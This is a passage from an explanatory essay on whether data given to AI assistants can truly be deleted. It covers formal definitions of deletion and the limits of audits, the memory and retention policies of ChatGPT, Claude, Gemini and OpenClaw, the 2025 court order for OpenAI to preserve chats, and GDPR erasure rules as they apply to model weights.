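By day 10, the assistant may already have passed the remark outside the operator's systems, for example by telling an outside purchasing service why it should not order from Norvik. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion in a way that covers this case. The definition compares two runs of the same system. In the real run, a user sends data to a data collector and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal run, the user sends neither the data nor the request. Everyone else, including other users and outside companies, belongs to the environment.

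Let $S$ be the contents of the collector's memory at the end and $V$ everything the environment has seen, with superscripts for the real and the ideal run. The collector complies if, for every test $D$ that tries to tell the runs apart,

$$\left|P\left(D(S^{real}, V^{real}) = 1\right) - P\left(D(S^{ideal}, V^{ideal}) = 1\right)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. This resembles the comparison with a never-exposed control, but it adds $V$. Once the purchasing service has read about the dispute, $V^{real}$ differs from $V^{ideal}$, and nothing that the operator does to its own store can undo that. Under the strict definition, a collector must therefore never share a user's data if the user might later want them deleted.

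That would rule out many useful services, so Garg and colleagues also offer a weaker version for collectors that share data but make reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests. Under this version, the Norvik assistant would also have to ask the purchasing service to delete the explanation. An auditor could check that the assistant sent the request and got a reply, but verifying that the service deleted the explanation would be a separate problem involving a different operator.

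The strict definition also implies that logging a deletion makes it incomplete. The ideal run contains no deletion request, so an entry stating that the user deleted something on day 10 is a forbidden trace, even if it says nothing about Norvik. An operator therefore has to choose how much of a trace to keep. For most users, a bare entry with a date is probably a good trade, but someone who wants to conceal that there was ever anything to delete might disagree.

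Garg and colleagues have to exclude some cases to make their definition workable. In one, a service gives a user a pseudonym computed from their real name, and the user opens a second account under the pseudonym. If the user deletes only the first account, the second still carries information about the real name, and the service couldn't have known this. They exclude such cases by assuming that the user passes nothing from the deleted exchanges to the rest of the system. A user who wrote on day 7 that it was good to leave Norvik out would break the same assumption.

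### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

Garg and colleagues assume that the data collector is honest. They don't offer a way for it to prove a deletion to the user, because a dishonest collector could always have made a secret copy.

The reasoning applies to any method of checking at a distance. Imagine two operators who run identical systems. One is honest. The other copied the Norvik record to a disconnected disk on day 3 and has otherwise done exactly the same as the first. On day 11 an auditor sends both of them questions, and demands hashes and cryptographic proofs. The second operator leaves the disk in a drawer and runs the honest operator's program on its main system, so the auditor receives the same answers from both, or answers with the same probabilities if the program uses randomness:

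$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{secret copy}) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{no copy})$$

The dishonest operator will always pass any test that the honest operator always passes. Better cryptography can't change this, because the dishonest operator gives only true answers about its main system. An in-person inspection might find the disk, but only if the inspectors search the place where it is kept.

The same limit applies to weights. A provider can prove that it trained a new model without the remark and still keep the old model or the training data elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs can't stop a provider from secretly passing users' data to others. Deletion from external memory is easier to verify than deletion from weights when someone can inspect the system, but it is no easier when the operator hides a copy outside that system.

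Garg and colleagues note that proofs of deletion may be possible under special conditions. One is a limit on how much the device can store, which a 2010 method by Perito and Tsudik relies on. The auditor fills the whole memory of a small device with random data and then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything it held in order to answer correctly. If the memory holds $n$ bits and the device secretly keeps $k$ bits of its old contents, it has room for only $n-k$ bits of the new data, and so

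$$P(\text{correct answer}) \le \frac{2^{\,n-k}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-k}$$

A device that kept just 40 bits, about five letters of text, would pass the audit less than once in a trillion attempts. The device can send a short code instead of returning all the data. It computes the code from the data, using a key that the auditor sends last.

The other special condition is that the data is stored in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, and chat messages don't meet it.

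The method for small devices requires the auditor to know how much memory the device has and to prevent it from getting help from another machine during the test. A household assistant that keeps its memories on a single chip might pass once someone disconnects it from the network, if it has never sent the memories elsewhere. A cloud service can't pass, because the auditor can't know how much storage it has.

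## What deployed assistants delete and what they keep

Users of a cloud assistant can't verify a deletion themselves, so they depend on the provider's published rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and change them often.

### Deleting a memory and deleting a chat

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one does not delete the other. To remove what they had told ChatGPT about the Norvik dispute, a user would have to delete both the chat and the memory, correct the memory summary, delete any saved files that mention the dispute and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

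The leftover chat matters because ChatGPT can draw on past chats directly. If a user deletes everything shown in the memory summary, turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. The "Don't mention this again" control suppresses a fact by making ChatGPT refer to it less often, without deleting its source. OpenAI also cautions that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, which may partly explain why Jarin and colleagues still got deleted details from ChatGPT after 48 hours.

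Anthropic announced a change to Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The older version summarised a user's chats and updated the summary within 24 hours, so deleting a chat also removed its content from the summary. The new version saves separate topics during the conversation. As of August 2026, deleting a chat no longer removes the memories made from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

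The new memory is easier to inspect because users can read, edit and delete each topic. But they now have to find the derived copies themselves, which the old version did for them. Anthropic doesn't log the changes that members of company accounts make to their memories, so an auditor couldn't use its log to confirm that an employee had deleted the memory about Norvik.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of October 2026, deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it for personalisation. Users can edit a separate memory summary, and their saved instructions stay until they delete them. Gemini can also carry out tasks on a remote computer, where it saves notes and code. These files could easily include a purchasing plan like the one from day 7. Deleting the chat history doesn't affect them, and users have to clear them in another menu.

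The companies also keep deleted chats for different periods. The table combines the Gemini notice with OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of July 2026, and the general retention policy of Google, also as of July 2026:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time until a deleted chat leaves storage | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | About two months, or up to six in backups |
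| Copies without the user's name or account | Exempt from the 30-day limit | Up to five years, if the user allows training | Up to three years, if a human reviewed the chat |

All three companies make further exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic, for example, may keep a chat for two years if its systems flag it as breaking the rules.

Separating a chat from an account doesn't necessarily make it anonymous. A message about a small firm's dispute with Norvik might identify the firm to anyone who knows the industry.

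### Chats already used for training

As of July 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't use deleted chats to train future models, but a deleted chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. The Norvik remark would therefore stay in training data only if a training run had begun using it before day 10.

As of October 2026, Google trains on saved Gemini activity, and OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user's settings allow it. A saved OpenAI memory that outlives its chat could therefore still become training data. OpenAI's articles on memory and retention describe no way to remove a chat from a finished model. Because no practical method reliably removes information from a finished model, it is safest to assume that deleting data doesn't remove it from trained models at any of the three companies.

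This matters less if the purchasing firm has a business account, since OpenAI doesn't train on data from those accounts by default. Even with a personal account, a remark that appears once in the training data, among billions of others, is unlikely to be memorised.

### An agent that keeps its memory on the owner's computer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. As of November 2026, it keeps its memory in plain text files, according to its *Memory overview*. One file holds the user's preferences, another holds long-term facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. A background process called dreaming moves useful material from the notes into the long-term file. The owner can open any of these files, search for "Norvik" and delete the sentence containing it.

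The computer also stores transcripts of past conversations and a search index, which don't change when the owner edits one text file. OpenClaw has a command, *memory forget*, that performs a closure deletion. The owner selects a conversation, and the software lists what it would remove. It then erases every memory that its provenance records trace to that conversation, along with the matching index entries and embeddings. It also marks the conversation as forgotten so dreaming won't bring its contents back.

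The command works on whole conversations, not single facts. If the user had asked for printer toner in the same conversation as the remark about Norvik, the command would also delete memories of that request. It also deletes the whole of a memory with several sources, such as the day-5 summary.

OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists what the command leaves behind, including the original transcripts, paraphrases without provenance, outside backups and the memories of other agents. The command reports files that the agent edited directly but doesn't necessarily delete them, so the purchasing plan would probably survive if the agent had written it this way. The developers warn that an empty preview doesn't guarantee that all related information is gone. They also cite the study of leftover embeddings by Chakraborttii and colleagues, and acknowledge that marking a conversation as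 forgotten doesn't prove it was physically erased.

These limits are considerable, but the owner can deal with most of them because they have the same access as an operator. They can read the plan, delete the transcripts and rebuild the index.

They have no such access to the model's provider. Unless the model runs on the owner's computer, each request sends the provider the text in the context window. OpenClaw loads the long-term file at the start of each session, so once the remark is in that file, the provider receives it every session. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days for inputs and outputs sent through its API, with exceptions for legal requirements, rule enforcement and separate agreements. If the last session containing the remark was on day 10, the provider could still hold a copy on day 40.

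A local model avoids this, as long as the backup models are local too. Otherwise, OpenClaw may send the conversation to an outside provider when the local model fails. An outside embedding service would also receive the text of the notes it processes.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a court stopped OpenAI from following its deletion rules. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep chats that might contain evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

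In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reverse the order. He thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

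According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as developers who used OpenAI's API without an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions.

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this requirement didn't apply to data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI also had to keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing limited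 data from April to September 2025.

Some of that data may still exist, since the court had not yet ruled on the main claims in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

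Suppose a user in the United States had told ChatGPT about Norvik on 3 June 2025 and deleted the chat on 10 June. The chat would have disappeared from their account, and OpenAI says it could use the preserved copy only to meet legal obligations. A paired behavioural test would therefore have found no influence from that copy. The deletion would have been enough for a user who wanted to undo the remark's effect on the assistant, but not for one who wanted nobody to be able to read the remark.

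### What European law requires

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only in certain circumstances, such as when a person withdraws the consent on which the processing depended or the company no longer needs the data. The company must then erase the data "without undue delay", and normally has one month to respond. It may refuse if, among other reasons, it needs the data for legal claims or European or national law requires it to keep them. An American court order is not in itself such a law, though the exception for legal claims might apply.

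The Norvik remark is a borderline case. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a dispute between two firms is not personal data by itself. But the message is linked to its author's account, so it probably counts as that person's data. The same would then apply to a summary or embedding, as long as someone could reasonably connect it with that person. The law also exempts purely personal or household activities, which could cover someone who runs OpenClaw at home, but not a firm that uses it for purchasing.

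A provider that separates a chat from a user's account would still have to treat it as personal data if the provider could trace it to its author. This follows from *EDPS v SRB*, in which the European Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data without names can be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned.

Thirty-two European data protection authorities began a joint investigation in March 2025 into how organisations handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, chose the subject partly because people often use the right to erasure and often complain about it.

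### Whether weights contain personal data

A stored memory about a person is clearly subject to Article 17, but regulators disagree about whether a model's weights are. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, which the authority believes no longer refer to an identifiable person. On this view, people can demand erasure from an assistant's inputs and outputs, but not from the model.

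The European Data Protection Board took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It held that regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use.

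The Board's approach fits the evidence from relearning experiments better than the Hamburg argument does. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it to bring back suppressed facts, so a regulator would have good reason to count fine-tuning among the reasonable means. The opinion doesn't mention relearning tests, however. A regulator might also see less risk in a model whose weights are secret. The Hamburg argument is stronger for a remark that appeared once in the training data than for facts about a celebrity.

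Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it didn't store them. These were first-instance rulings about different kinds of model, and neither decides what counts as personal data.

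Even regulators who accept that weights can contain personal data require less for weights than for stored records. In its 2025 guidance, the French regulator CNIL prefers retraining where it is proportionate, but otherwise allows suppression, such as filtering a model's outputs. By contrast, a company that hid a customer's address from search results but left it in the database would hardly satisfy Article 17. Under the Board's opinion, regulators may go much further when a company has trained a model unlawfully, and order it to erase the training data or even the whole model.

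In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority that challenges the use of suppression. ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. It stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to prevent such errors. But fine-tuning could also leave the information in the weights, so even if the complaint fully succeeded, the man might have no way to tell whether it was gone.
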